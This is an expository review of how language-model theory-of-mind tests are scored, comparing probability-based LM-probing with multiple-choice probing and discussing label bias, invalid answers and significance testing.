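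In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing the output of layer 24 changed the answer on the colour task, but replacing the output of an earlier layer did not. The model therefore selects a label fairly late. Most of the effect comes from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions in the text. In the layers after layer 24, a few attention components raise the probability of the selected label.

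Unusual labels make the process less direct. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes favoured A, B, C and D at first and switched to the right set only in a late layer. Training has evidently biased these models towards certain labels, whatever the prompt contains. The method covers only questions that the model answers correctly in both versions, so it describes only how binding works when it succeeds.

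### A preference for a label or a place

A model can have adequate symbol binding and still be biased towards one label. Zheng and colleagues showed this with MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, by placing every right answer under A, then every right answer under B, and so on. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three of the models they tested.

| Model | Original order | All under A | All under B | All under C | All under D |
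|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The questions and options are the same in every column. Llama 30B tends to choose A. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly across the letters, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. When all the right answers are under A, it overtakes GPT-3.5-Turbo.

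Position bias here covers both a preference for a label and a preference for a place in the list. The two normally coincide, because A comes first. To try to separate them, Zheng and colleagues scrambled the labels, for example as B, D, A, C, so that a label no longer went with a fixed place. In a second test, they removed the labels and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write out the option it chose. They measured the bias by calculating the percentage of questions the model got right when the answer was A, when it was B, and so on, and taking the standard deviation of these percentages. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 in the normal format, 5.1 with scrambled labels and 1.0 without labels. They conclude that the label itself is the main cause of the bias.

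This fits GPT-3.5-Turbo well, but the results for other models are less clear. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a marked preference for certain positions after the labels were removed. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three sets of questions, perhaps because the label and position preferences had been offsetting each other. When Zheng and colleagues removed the labels for the open models, they also changed the scoring method, comparing the length-averaged probabilities of the option texts instead. This may account for some of the change.

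Simple instructions did not remove the bias. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly left the imbalance at 6.1, and asking it to reason step by step brought the imbalance to 4.5. The bias also follows no fixed pattern. It differs between models of one family trained on the same data, and worked examples can reverse it. Llama 30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with five.

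#### Averaging over both orders

Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a label is proportional to the product of two factors, one for the label and one for the content of the option. With logarithms the product becomes a sum, so for two options:

> log-odds of the right answer = content preference + label preference

Suppose a model's content preference for the right answer is 0.8 and its preference for the label A is 1.2, both in natural log-odds (the discussion of LM-probing used base 2). The label preference raises the log-odds of the right answer when that answer is labeled A and lowers them when it is labeled B. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

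| Label of the right answer | Log-odds of the right answer | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 | 0.88 | right |
| B | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 | 0.40 | wrong |
| Average of the two log-odds | 0.8 | 0.69 | right |

Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the label preference and recovers the content preference of 0.8. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.64, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.58. The right answer still has the higher probability, but the preference for it looks weaker than it is.

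If the researcher scores each order separately, this item counts as right once and wrong once, for a score of 50%. If the researcher averages the two orders before scoring, it counts as right. Separate scoring better estimates how often someone who asks the question once, in an arbitrary order, will get the right letter, while averaging better shows which location the model favours when the label plays no part.

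Averaging requires the probabilities of the labels. At temperature zero, the model in the example answers "A" both times, so a researcher who sees only the written replies can't tell which content it prefers. The researcher could estimate the probabilities by sampling many replies at a higher temperature. Averaging also assumes that the label preference stays the same when the options swap places, and that the content preference doesn't depend on their order.

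Computing every order takes a lot of compute when there are many options. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate the label preference on a small share of the test items, such as 5%, and remove its effect from the model's answers to the rest.

A constant preference for one label distorts accuracy. It does not distort sensitivity to knowledge state as long as the drawer has the same label in the false-belief story and its control, because the preference then cancels out, as a constant preference for a word does in LM-probing.

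#### Swapped options in false-belief stories

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) swapped the two answer options in false-belief items based on Kosinski's. They used 20 unexpected-contents stories and 20 unexpected-transfer stories, each with one question about the character's belief and one about reality. An item counted as correct only if the model got both questions right. The match rate is the share of results, right or wrong, that stayed the same after the swap. The table gives accuracy and match rate for five of their nine models.

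| Model | Contents: accuracy | Contents: match rate | Transfer: accuracy | Transfer: match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 1.00 | 85% | 1.00 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 57.5% | 0.55 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 0.30 | 15% | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 1.00 |

Swapping the order of the options in the unexpected-contents items changed most of Llama 3 8B's results. Li and colleagues conclude that the scores of this model and Mistral 7B are unreliable as a measure of theory of mind. Some of the changes may have been random, since the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.5. The results for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B hardly changed, which suggests that position bias matters much less in the stronger models of 2024, at least for short stories with two options.

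A match rate is informative only alongside accuracy, even when it is perfect, as on the transfer stories. Mistral 7B got 5% of these items right, so most of its consistent results were failures. If the match rate refers to whole items, even a model that always answers "A" would get a perfect match rate. The belief and reality questions have different answers, so this model would get one of them wrong in either order and fail every item both times.

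### When the first letter and the written answer differ

Label scoring uses the probabilities of the first token after the prompt, but an instruction-tuned model often starts its reply with something other than an answer label. Suppose that after the question about Mara's keys, "The" has a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.06 and "B" 0.03. Label scoring records A, but when the model writes a full reply, it produces "The answer is B". A and B together have only 9% of the probability, and replies that start with another token could favour B or decline to answer.

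*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token label scores with the answers that instruction-tuned models write, and concluded that the scores heavily misrepresent those answers. The mismatch is worst on sensitive topics, where the model is likely to refuse. The scores also depended more on the prompt's format and were more biased towards certain options than the written answers were. Refusals should be rarer in false-belief tests, since the location of Mara's keys is not a sensitive topic.

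Earlier work on position bias and on disturbances such as typos or additional options looked only at the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token scores, including scores corrected by the method of Zheng and colleagues, with the models' written answers. It found that instruction-tuned models were more robust when judged by their written answers. Some of the bias that researchers have measured by label scoring may therefore not appear in the answers that users read.

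The difference is even larger for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of "A" directly after the prompt reflects none of that reasoning, though the final letter may depend on it. For these models, extracting the letter from the finished reply is the appropriate variant. For base models, label probabilities are the appropriate variant. Wilf and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 2 tended to continue the question instead of following the instruction, which leaves no letter to extract, but the label probabilities are still available.

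### Clues in the options

The options alone can give away the answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed models the options without the question. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the most frequent answer. Larger models tended to do better. One possible reason models can beat the baseline without the question is that right answers written by people may differ in style from wrong answers written by a program. The paper recommends producing all options in the same way and reporting the options-only score next to the normal one.

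True-belief controls protect a false-belief test from most of these clues, because the two options stay the same while the right answer changes between the story and its control. This protection fails if the order of the options depends on which one is right, for instance if the right location always comes first. Tests with only false-belief stories lack the protection altogether. If the character in such a test always leaves her things in a sensible place and someone else moves them to an odd one, a model can get a perfect score by always choosing the sensible place.

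One such clue is how familiar an option is. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with factual questions whose answers are people, places and other named things. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and varied the wrong options while keeping the question and the right answer fixed. In their "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one, and they report that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time.

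That figure overstates the effect of popularity, because when every wrong option is more popular than the right one, every mistake is a choice of a more popular option, whatever caused it. The accuracies are more informative. Compared with randomly chosen wrong options, very popular ones barely changed accuracy for three of the four open models in the main comparison and raised it from 29.3% to 33.6% for the fourth, Gemma 2 9B. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names with no connection to the question are easy to rule out. Mixing one very popular wrong option with two moderately popular ones lowered accuracy for all four models by 3 to 6 percentage points.

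The popular trap did lower some stronger models' scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and the reasoning model o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. The choice of wrong options can therefore affect more capable models too. None of the questions involved a character's beliefs, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to stories like Mara's, where both options are ordinary objects the story has already mentioned.

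Abdallah and colleagues had five open models answer questions without options, then gave each model the popular-trap version of the questions it had answered correctly. The models chose the right option only 52% of the time, so listing options can evidently lead a model away from an answer it gives unaided. The cause may be the popular wrong options, weak binding or position bias. These can't be separated without a matching figure for the same questions with ordinary wrong options, and there is none.

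### Replies that name no option

Unlike LM-probing, letter extraction can fail to produce an answer, because the model's reply can match no option or more than one. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* reports this problem only with MC-probing, where models gave replies such as "none of the above" and "both", even after a worked example in the right format. These replies came particularly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and the paper links them to training that encourages models to hedge when they might be wrong.

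Label scoring always returns one of the options, even when the model would have given an invalid answer. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.02, "B" 0.01 and nearly all the rest to the beginning of a refusal, label scoring records A. The researcher gets a complete set of answers, with no sign that the model would have declined.

With letter extraction, the researcher has to decide how to count invalid answers. Suppose a test has 100 items with two options each, and the model gives 80 valid answers, 60 of them correct. Its accuracy is 75% if the invalid answers are excluded, 60% if they are counted as wrong, and 70% if each gets half a point, the expected score from guessing.

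| Treatment of the 20 invalid answers | Calculation | Score | Score for guessing on the 80 valid items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% | 40% |
| Count each as half right, like a guess | (60 + 10) / 100 | 70% | 50% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 80 | 75% | 50% |

The same replies give scores 15 points apart. The score expected from guessing also changes. When invalid answers count as wrong, a model can score below 50% even if its valid answers are better than chance.

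Leaving out the invalid answers is misleading if they are concentrated in one kind of item. Suppose the 100 items are 50 false-belief stories and 50 controls, and all 20 invalid answers are to false-belief stories. If the model gets 48 of the controls and 12 of the remaining 30 false-belief stories right, it still scores 75% overall, but only 40% on the false-belief stories.

#### The Llama 2 results

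Wilf and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested four models on two-option belief questions. The questions came from ToMi and from BigTOM, a set of everyday stories that GPT-4 wrote from templates. ToMi's questions originally had no options, and models sometimes gave answers such as "the front yard" when both containers were there. Listing the two containers as options removed that ambiguity. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a plain prompt, rather than the special prompts the study was about.

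| Model | BigTOM: false belief | BigTOM: true belief | ToMi: false belief | ToMi: true belief | ToMi: memory and reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 47.5 | 59.75 | 28.25 | 50.75 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 41.25 | 61.5 | 39.25 | 50.25 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41 | 91.75 | 67.25 | 54.25 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 96 | 25.5 | 90.75 | 100 |

Both Llama models score below 50% on false beliefs in both datasets. Wilf and colleagues note that models could decline to answer, which the Llama models often did, and that declining can push a score below chance. They don't give the rate, so the share of errors that comes from declining is uncertain.

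The true-belief scores allow a rough check on whether declined answers lowered the false-belief scores. If a model's answers were always valid but did not depend on what the character knew, its false-belief and true-belief accuracies would add up to about 100%, because any bias towards one location would raise one accuracy as much as it lowered the other. On ToMi, the sum is 79% for the 7B model and 89.5% for the 13B model, so either some answers were not valid or the character's knowledge moved the answers in the wrong direction. On BigTOM, the sums are 107% and 103%, so a bias towards what is actually true is enough to explain the low false-belief scores, even if the models never declined to answer.

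A score far below 50% can also come from valid answers. On ToMi's first-order questions, GPT-4 got 2% of the false-belief items and 99.5% of the true-belief items right, so it nearly always chose the object's real location. The Llama models also had trouble with the memory and reality questions, which involve no beliefs. Their false-belief scores therefore reflect difficulties with the story or the format as well as with belief attribution.

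Invalid answers can also distort a comparison between two prompts. Wilf and colleagues' method first has the model list the events the character knows about, then has it answer the question from that list alone. On ToMi's false-belief questions, this raised Llama 2 7B's score from 28.25% to 40%. But for the Llama models, the new ToMi prompt also included an instruction, absent from the plain prompt, not to say that there is too little information. Some of the gain may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than better answers about beliefs.

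Adding an option such as "none of the above" would give the model a valid way to decline, but models use such options poorly. When Abdallah and colleagues made "none of the above" the right answer, the open models they tested chose it only 11% of the time on average. Rates varied widely between models. On one question set, Qwen 2.5 7B chose it in 3.2% of cases and DeepSeek V2 Lite in 68.6%. Even a high rate is hard to interpret, because the model may have ruled out the other options or may tend to decline whenever it can.

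## How far apart are the two methods' results?

In 2023, Shapira and colleagues used LM-probing and MC-probing on the same model and the same questions. The two methods had equal accuracy on one dataset and were 5 percentage points apart on the other. Few researchers have repeated this comparison, so the evidence on newer models comes mostly from studies that change one part of the procedure, such as the wording of the prompt or whether the model sees the options. The differences in those studies range from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on the model.

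### The comparison from 2023

Shapira and colleagues drew 400 random questions from ToMi and 400 from SocialIQa, a 2019 dataset of three-option questions about everyday social situations. In one SocialIQa question, Robin plays a hero who fights an angry villain in a school play, and the options describe how the others would feel afterwards: "sorry for the villain", "hopeful that Robin will succeed" or "like Robin should lose". SocialIQa asks about motives, reactions and what happens next, so only ToMi tests belief attribution directly. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

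| Model | SocialIQa: LM | SocialIQa: MC | SocialIQa: CoT | ToMi: LM | ToMi: MC | ToMi: CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 67 | 67 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 67 | 69 | – | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | – | 79 | 72 | – | 70 | 73 |

The figures are the same in the preprint and the published version. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have no LM score because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities. The comparison of LM-probing with MC-probing therefore covers only one model, text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 from late 2022.

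Always giving the most frequent answer would score 36% on SocialIQa and 56% on ToMi. On ToMi, text-davinci-003 scored only 11 points above that baseline with both methods. CoT-probing raised text-davinci-003's score by another 4 points on ToMi and by 8 on SocialIQa, but lowered GPT-4's score on SocialIQa by 7.

The equal scores on ToMi may not be typical even of models from that period. With MC-probing, the previous version, text-davinci-002, scored 39% on ToMi and 19% on SocialIQa, well below both baselines. AI21's instruction-tuned model j2-grande-instruct scored 0% on ToMi, although the corresponding base model scored 50%. Guessing between two locations would give about 50%, so the 0% most likely comes from replies that did not count as answers. LM-probing cannot produce invalid answers, so it would probably have given this model a much higher score.

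### Is a difference of 5 points significant?

On 400 SocialIQa questions, LM-probing got 220 right (55%) and MC-probing got 240 right (60%). Whether chance could explain this difference depends on how many questions only one method got right. If MC-probing got 20 questions right that LM-probing got wrong, and the other 380 results were the same, MC-probing has a clear advantage. If 180 questions were right only with MC-probing and 160 only with LM-probing, the difference could easily be due to chance.

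McNemar's test makes this precise. It uses only the questions on which exactly one method was right. Call the number that were right only with MC-probing *b*, and the number that were right only with LM-probing *c*:

> test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither method had an advantage, a changed question would be equally likely to fall into either group. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. Here b − c is 20, so the numerator is 400, and the difference is significant only if at most 104 questions changed.

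| Questions that changed | Right only with MC-probing | Right only with LM-probing | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| 104 | 62 | 42 | 3.85 | just under 0.05 |
| 196 | 108 | 88 | 2.04 | 0.15 |
| 340 | 180 | 160 | 1.18 | 0.28 |

All four rows fit the published accuracies. The third row is what one would expect if the two methods' correct answers were independent. The methods must agree much more often than that for the 5-point difference to be significant. This is plausible, since both test the same model on the same questions, but it can't be confirmed from the accuracies alone. The accuracies are also rounded to whole percentages, so the real difference could be anywhere from 17 to 23 questions, and the limit could be anywhere from 75 to 137 changed questions instead of 104.

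The 13-point difference between LM-probing and CoT-probing on SocialIQa is much more reliable. It amounts to about 52 of the 400 questions, and it would be statistically significant even if every question had been answered correctly under one method and incorrectly under the other.

A significant result would show only that the difference is unlikely to come from the particular questions in the sample. Rewording either prompt could still shrink or reverse the difference.

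### Equal scores with different answers

LM-probing and MC-probing both score 67% on ToMi, or 268 of 400 questions. With these scores, they could agree on every question, or disagree on as many as 264 (66%) if each were right on all 132 questions the other got wrong. If their results were independent, they would disagree on about 44%.

Disagreement of this kind matters most when it separates false-belief stories from true-belief controls. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each, and the model gets these results:

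| Method | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-probing | 80% | 54% | 67% |
| MC-probing | 54% | 80% | 67% |

LM-probing leans towards the start location and MC-probing towards the end location. Their results differ by 26 points on false-belief stories and by the same amount in the opposite direction on controls, so the differences cancel out in the overall score.

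The ToMi comparison has no separate LM and MC figures for false-belief questions. Its totals also include memory and reality questions, which do not require belief attribution. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the two methods agree about false beliefs.

### Why newer comparisons are rare

Sap and colleagues also used both methods in a March 2023 appendix, testing GPT-3 and two of its successors. Studies from 2025 and 2026 usually use only one. Rivière and colleagues used LM-probing throughout, as did Kouwenhoven and colleagues. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probability of each candidate answer directly after the word "Answer:" and does not apply a second method to the same questions.

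The tests have also moved towards written answers. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the answer formats of eight datasets of belief questions. The formats include free answers, true or false, and choices among up to 15 options. Researchers could still apply LM-probing to many of these questions, but only with access to the model's probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models often do not provide.

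Comparing scores from different papers is not a reliable way to measure how far apart the two methods' results are, because the studies differ in more than the method. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 73.4% with LM-probing in the 2026 study by Trott, Taylor and colleagues, while Li and colleagues reported 85% and 100% for Llama 3 70B with MC-probing. But Li and colleagues used different stories and no true-belief controls, and they required a right answer to both the belief and the reality question. Any of these choices could explain the difference of 12 to 27 points.

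### Questions and unfinished sentences

LM-probing usually scores the end of an unfinished sentence, while MC-probing uses a question. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested how much this difference affects results when the scoring stays the same. Their main experiment used LM-probing with unfinished sentences to test 41 open-weight models from five families on the 192 balanced passages. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for human readers.

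The researchers also tested each model for sensitivity to knowledge state, using the same kind of regression as the 2022 study of GPT-3. After they corrected for running 41 tests, 14 models showed sensitivity, always in the right direction. The other 27 may still have some sensitivity that a test with only 12 scenarios cannot detect. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The researchers separately tested seven more models, most of them larger, and all seven were sensitive, including Mixtral 8×7B Instruct, whose accuracy was only 57.8%.

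The researchers then put the same passages into the chat format that each of 21 instruction-tuned models was trained on. After the story about the wine, they added the question "Where does David think the wine is?" They began the model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the" and compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

Average accuracy was 62% with the question and 59.4% with the unfinished sentence. The difference of 2.6 points (p = .03) amounts to about five passages out of 192. The best models did not benefit from the question, and the highest accuracy came from the unfinished sentence. The chat format and the question were introduced together, so either could account for the small gain.

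Both formats in this experiment are LM-probing, even though one contains a question. In each, the researchers scored the model by the log-odds of the two locations and never showed it a list of options. Asking a question instead of leaving a sentence unfinished made little difference on average for these models and passages. The researchers did not test listing the locations under A and B, so the experiment does not compare LM-probing with MC-probing.

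#### A much larger effect of the prompt

The effect can be far larger on harder questions. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested second-order beliefs with short texts. In one text, Ben believes that a cup is blue, but Anna knows that it is red. The model has to complete a sentence about what colour Anna thinks Ben believes the cup to be, and the right answer is "blue". Choosing at random between the two colours would give 50% accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored close to 50% with plain text but was right almost every time in chat format. The base version of the model scored 9% with plain text because it nearly always gave the cup's real colour. Its accuracy rose to 99% when the prompt led it through two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes.

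Steele and colleagues describe their results on second-order belief as preliminary. The texts follow a few fixed patterns, and the two-step prompt helps the model considerably. Still, the model continued each text with a colour and never chose among labelled options, so accuracy can differ greatly without any change from LM-probing to MC-probing. A study that compares the two methods needs to keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible, or it may attribute a difference caused by the prompt to the scoring.

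### Scoring the text or the label

Tsvilodub and colleagues come closest to directly comparing the two methods across several models, but they don't use false-belief stories. Their questions cover seven areas of language use, including irony, deceit, humour, metaphor and indirect requests. Each area has 20 to 40 questions, and each question has two, four or five possible answers.

The researchers scored the same questions in several ways, including LM-probing and label scoring, the variant of MC-probing that uses the labels' probabilities. In a third method, the model wrote a reply of up to 50 tokens, and they judged by hand whether it matched the right answer.

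Label scoring gave the highest accuracy for text-davinci-002, Llama 2 7B and Google's 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, written replies did best by a small margin and label scoring did worst. With text-davinci-002, each of the three methods was ahead in some areas and behind in others.

MC-probing can give a higher score than LM-probing for one model and a lower score for another, and the difference can reverse between kinds of question for the same model. The choice of method also appeared to matter more for the weaker models, although Tsvilodub and colleagues judged this from their charts, not from a statistical test.

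Questions about irony or deceit have something in common with belief attribution, since they often require working out what a speaker intends. But their answers are whole sentences that can differ greatly in length and wording, which can distort LM-probing in more ways than two short locations can. The two methods' results could therefore differ less on the question about Mara's keys than on questions about irony.

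### Written answers with and without options

Other studies let the model answer a question freely and then ask it the same question with a list of options. This isolates the visible list, a feature of MC-probing that LM-probing normally lacks. Neither format is LM-probing, because the studies don't compare the probabilities of the candidate answers.

#### Conversations with a missing participant

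*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. In one, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever while Kailey is getting a coffee. The question is what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The dataset has 1,415 such belief questions, each posed both in a free format and with two options. Here, one option is that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever, and the correct one is that Kailey does not know the breed. Unlike Mara, who believes something false, Kailey has no belief about the breed.

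Kim and colleagues marked the free replies by converting each reply and both options into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A reply counted as right if its embedding was closer to that of the correct option. The 13 instruction-tuned models generally did significantly worse with free replies than with options. But many scored around 50% or less even with the options, which is no better than guessing.

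Some of the difference may come from how replies are marked. The reply "Kailey doesn't know that Linda has a golden retriever" is correct but shares most of its words with the wrong option, so its embedding could be closer to that option's. The opposite error is also possible. Kim and colleagues note that nonsense, such as a character's name repeated many times, can be closer to the correct option, so they also measured how many words each reply shared with the correct answer.

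The models also did better when answering yes or no to whether each character knew the breed than when listing everyone who knew it. The marking differs here too, because a single wrong or missing name made the whole list wrong.

#### Current models with seven options

The most recent comparison is by You et al. (September 2026). Their questions contain up to five levels of belief, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" They asked 900 questions about 100 stories, first without options and then with seven. The options were the right answer, five wrong answers taken from states the story mentions, and "I don't know", which was never correct. They spread the right answers evenly over the seven option labels.

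The last column of the table is calculated from the free-answer scores. It shows the accuracy a model would reach when given options if it kept all its correct free answers and guessed on the rest, with a one-in-seven chance of being right each time.

| Model | Free answer | Seven options | Right answers kept, guesses on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
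| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% | 45.3% |

Compared with free answers, multiple-choice options raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 58 points and lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 6. They also moved Claude Opus 5.5 from last place to first, far ahead of the other models.

Gemini 3 Flash gained almost exactly what guessing would add, so its 10-point rise does not necessarily mean that it followed the stories better. The same is true of two open-weight models that You and colleagues tested. Gemma 4 31B rose from 33% to 45%, where guessing would have raised it to about 43%, and Qwen3 32B rose from 25% to 37%, where guessing would have raised it to about 36%. Both open-weight models also favoured option A.

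Guessing cannot explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5. When You and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step without options, it scored 59.1% on a larger set of 1,800 questions that included these stories and the same events written as dialogues. That is still far below its score with options. You and colleagues note that options can provide clues and let a model rule out wrong answers, and they use free answers as their main measure. Only one model showed an effect this large, so the result is a poor guide to how options affect scores in general.

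These questions are also much harder than the one about Mara's keys. Strong models have less room to improve on a first-order question with two locations, so providing answer options would probably make a smaller difference.

#### How many answers changed

GPT-6 Sol's scores in the two formats differ by only 2.9 points, or 26 questions out of 900, and McNemar's test found no significant difference (p = 0.12). Yet roughly 30% of the questions changed between right and wrong. This estimate comes from the p-value and the difference of 26, which together imply between about 250 and 290 changes, depending on the version of the test. About 150 questions went from wrong to right when the model was given the options, and about 120 went from right to wrong.

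The same calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives about 210 to 235 changed questions, slightly fewer than for GPT-6 Sol, although DeepSeek's accuracy changed twice as much. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs of the same model. Repeating each format would show how much the answers vary between runs.

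## Why do the two methods disagree?

LM-probing and MC-probing differ in at least five ways, so a gap between their scores may have more than one cause. In MC-probing, the prompt contains a question and a list of options, the answer is a label, and the model usually has to write a reply. The prompt often also includes instructions or worked examples. Each of these differences can make the test harder for a model without making the character's belief harder to work out. Some can also make the test easier, which helps explain why MC-probing gives higher scores than LM-probing for some models and lower scores for others.

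### From one method to the other, one change at a time

A researcher can find out which difference matters by turning LM-probing into MC-probing one step at a time. In this series for the Mara story, each format differs from the one above it by one change.

| Format | Change | Text after the story | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (LM-probing) | Mara thinks the keys are in | The more probable of "the drawer" and "the jar" |
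| 2 | Question | Where does Mara think the keys are? Answer: | As in format 1 |
| 3 | Visible options | Where does Mara think the keys are, the drawer or the jar? Answer: | As in format 1 |
| 4 | Labels on the options | Where does Mara think the keys are? A. the drawer B. the jar Answer: | As in format 1 |
| 5 | Label as the answer | As in format 4 | The more probable of "A" and "B" |
| 6 | Written reply | As in format 4 | The letter in the model's reply |
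| 7 | Instruction | As in format 4, with "Reply with A or B" before "Answer:" | As in format 6 |
| 8 | Worked example | As in format 7, after a solved item about someone else | As in format 6 |

Formats 1 to 4 use LM-probing, and formats 5 to 8 use MC-probing. Formats 4 and 5 use the same prompt, so any difference between their scores comes from scoring the label instead of the text.

Researchers have measured only parts of this series on false-belief stories. Trott, Taylor et al. measured the step from format 1 to format 2, which added 2.6 points on average, but they introduced a chat format at the same time. You et al. compared hidden and visible options, but they used written answers in both cases and labelled the visible options. No one seems to have measured the steps to formats 4 and 5 separately on such stories.

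Studies of other kinds of question fill some of the gaps. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* covers text scoring when the options are visible, and *My Answer is C* compares label probabilities with written replies. Most other studies compare format 1 or 2 directly with format 5, so they cannot separate the effect of seeing the options from the effect of answering with a label.

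The size of a step can also depend on the steps before it. Robinson and colleagues tested Codex on ANLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows percentage accuracy on the first part of ANLI, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Method | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-probing | 45.3 | 35.6 | 58.4 |
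| MC-probing | 33.2 | 61.7 | 64.2 |

One worked example lowered the LM score by 9.7 points and raised the MC score by 28.5, turning a 12-point lead for LM-probing into a 26-point lead for MC-probing. A researcher who adds examples only at the end of the series will therefore measure their effect on MC-probing but not on LM-probing. The LM figures are inflated, because Robinson and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the answer text and reported the one that did best on the test questions.

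### Task demands

A task demand is an ability that a test requires in addition to the one it is meant to measure. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where a child can fail a test because she misunderstands the question, has to remember too much, or cannot hold back her first response. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

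A test's demands are distinct from its difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sum into a word problem adds a demand, because the child must also understand the text. Similarly, asking where Tom thinks Mara will look makes the question about beliefs more difficult, while asking for the letter of the drawer adds a demand to the same question.

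Most steps in the series can add such a demand. Format 2 requires the model to treat the text as a question, format 5 requires symbol binding, and format 6 requires a reply that names exactly one option. On this account, a model can represent Mara's belief well enough to make "drawer" the more probable word and still fail at format 6.

Researchers can test this account by comparing models of different sizes. Hu and Frank expected the performance gap between an undemanding and a demanding format to be larger for less capable models, as it is for younger children. If the extra demands lowered every model's performance equally, the gap would be about the same at every size.

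### Direct probabilities and prompted answers

The main early evidence on what prompting changes comes from tests of grammar and word choice. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurements with "metalinguistic" prompts, which ask the model a question about a piece of language. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. All but text-curie-001 had been further trained to follow instructions.

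They ran four experiments:

| Experiment | Material | Direct measure | Prompted measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news texts | Probability of the real last word | Probability of the same word after a question or instruction |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "… the interview" | Which last word is more probable | The same, after a prompt that names both words |
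| Sentence judgement | 735 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence | Which sentence is more probable | "Yes" or "No" for each sentence on its own |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable | "1" or "2", with both sentences in the prompt |

Each experiment used one direct measure and three prompts: a simple question, an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and a more complex question that put the text farther from where the model had to answer. Only the last experiment compares LM-probing with MC-probing in the sense used here. In the first two, Hu and Levy scored the words of the answer under both conditions, so they measured the effect of a question or visible options without labels.

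The direct measure gave the best result in nearly every case. But the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted words best after the instruction. The complex question also worked relatively well for the largest Flan-T5 model at word prediction and for the two davinci models at word comparison. Every model that was above chance did better when it compared two sentences than when it judged each one alone.

Hu and Levy then checked whether the methods agreed on individual items. For each item, they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer under the direct measure and under each prompt, and correlated the two sets of values. For word prediction, they used the probability of the real last word instead. The correlation was generally strongest for word prediction with the simple question, and it weakened as the task or the prompt became less like next-word prediction.

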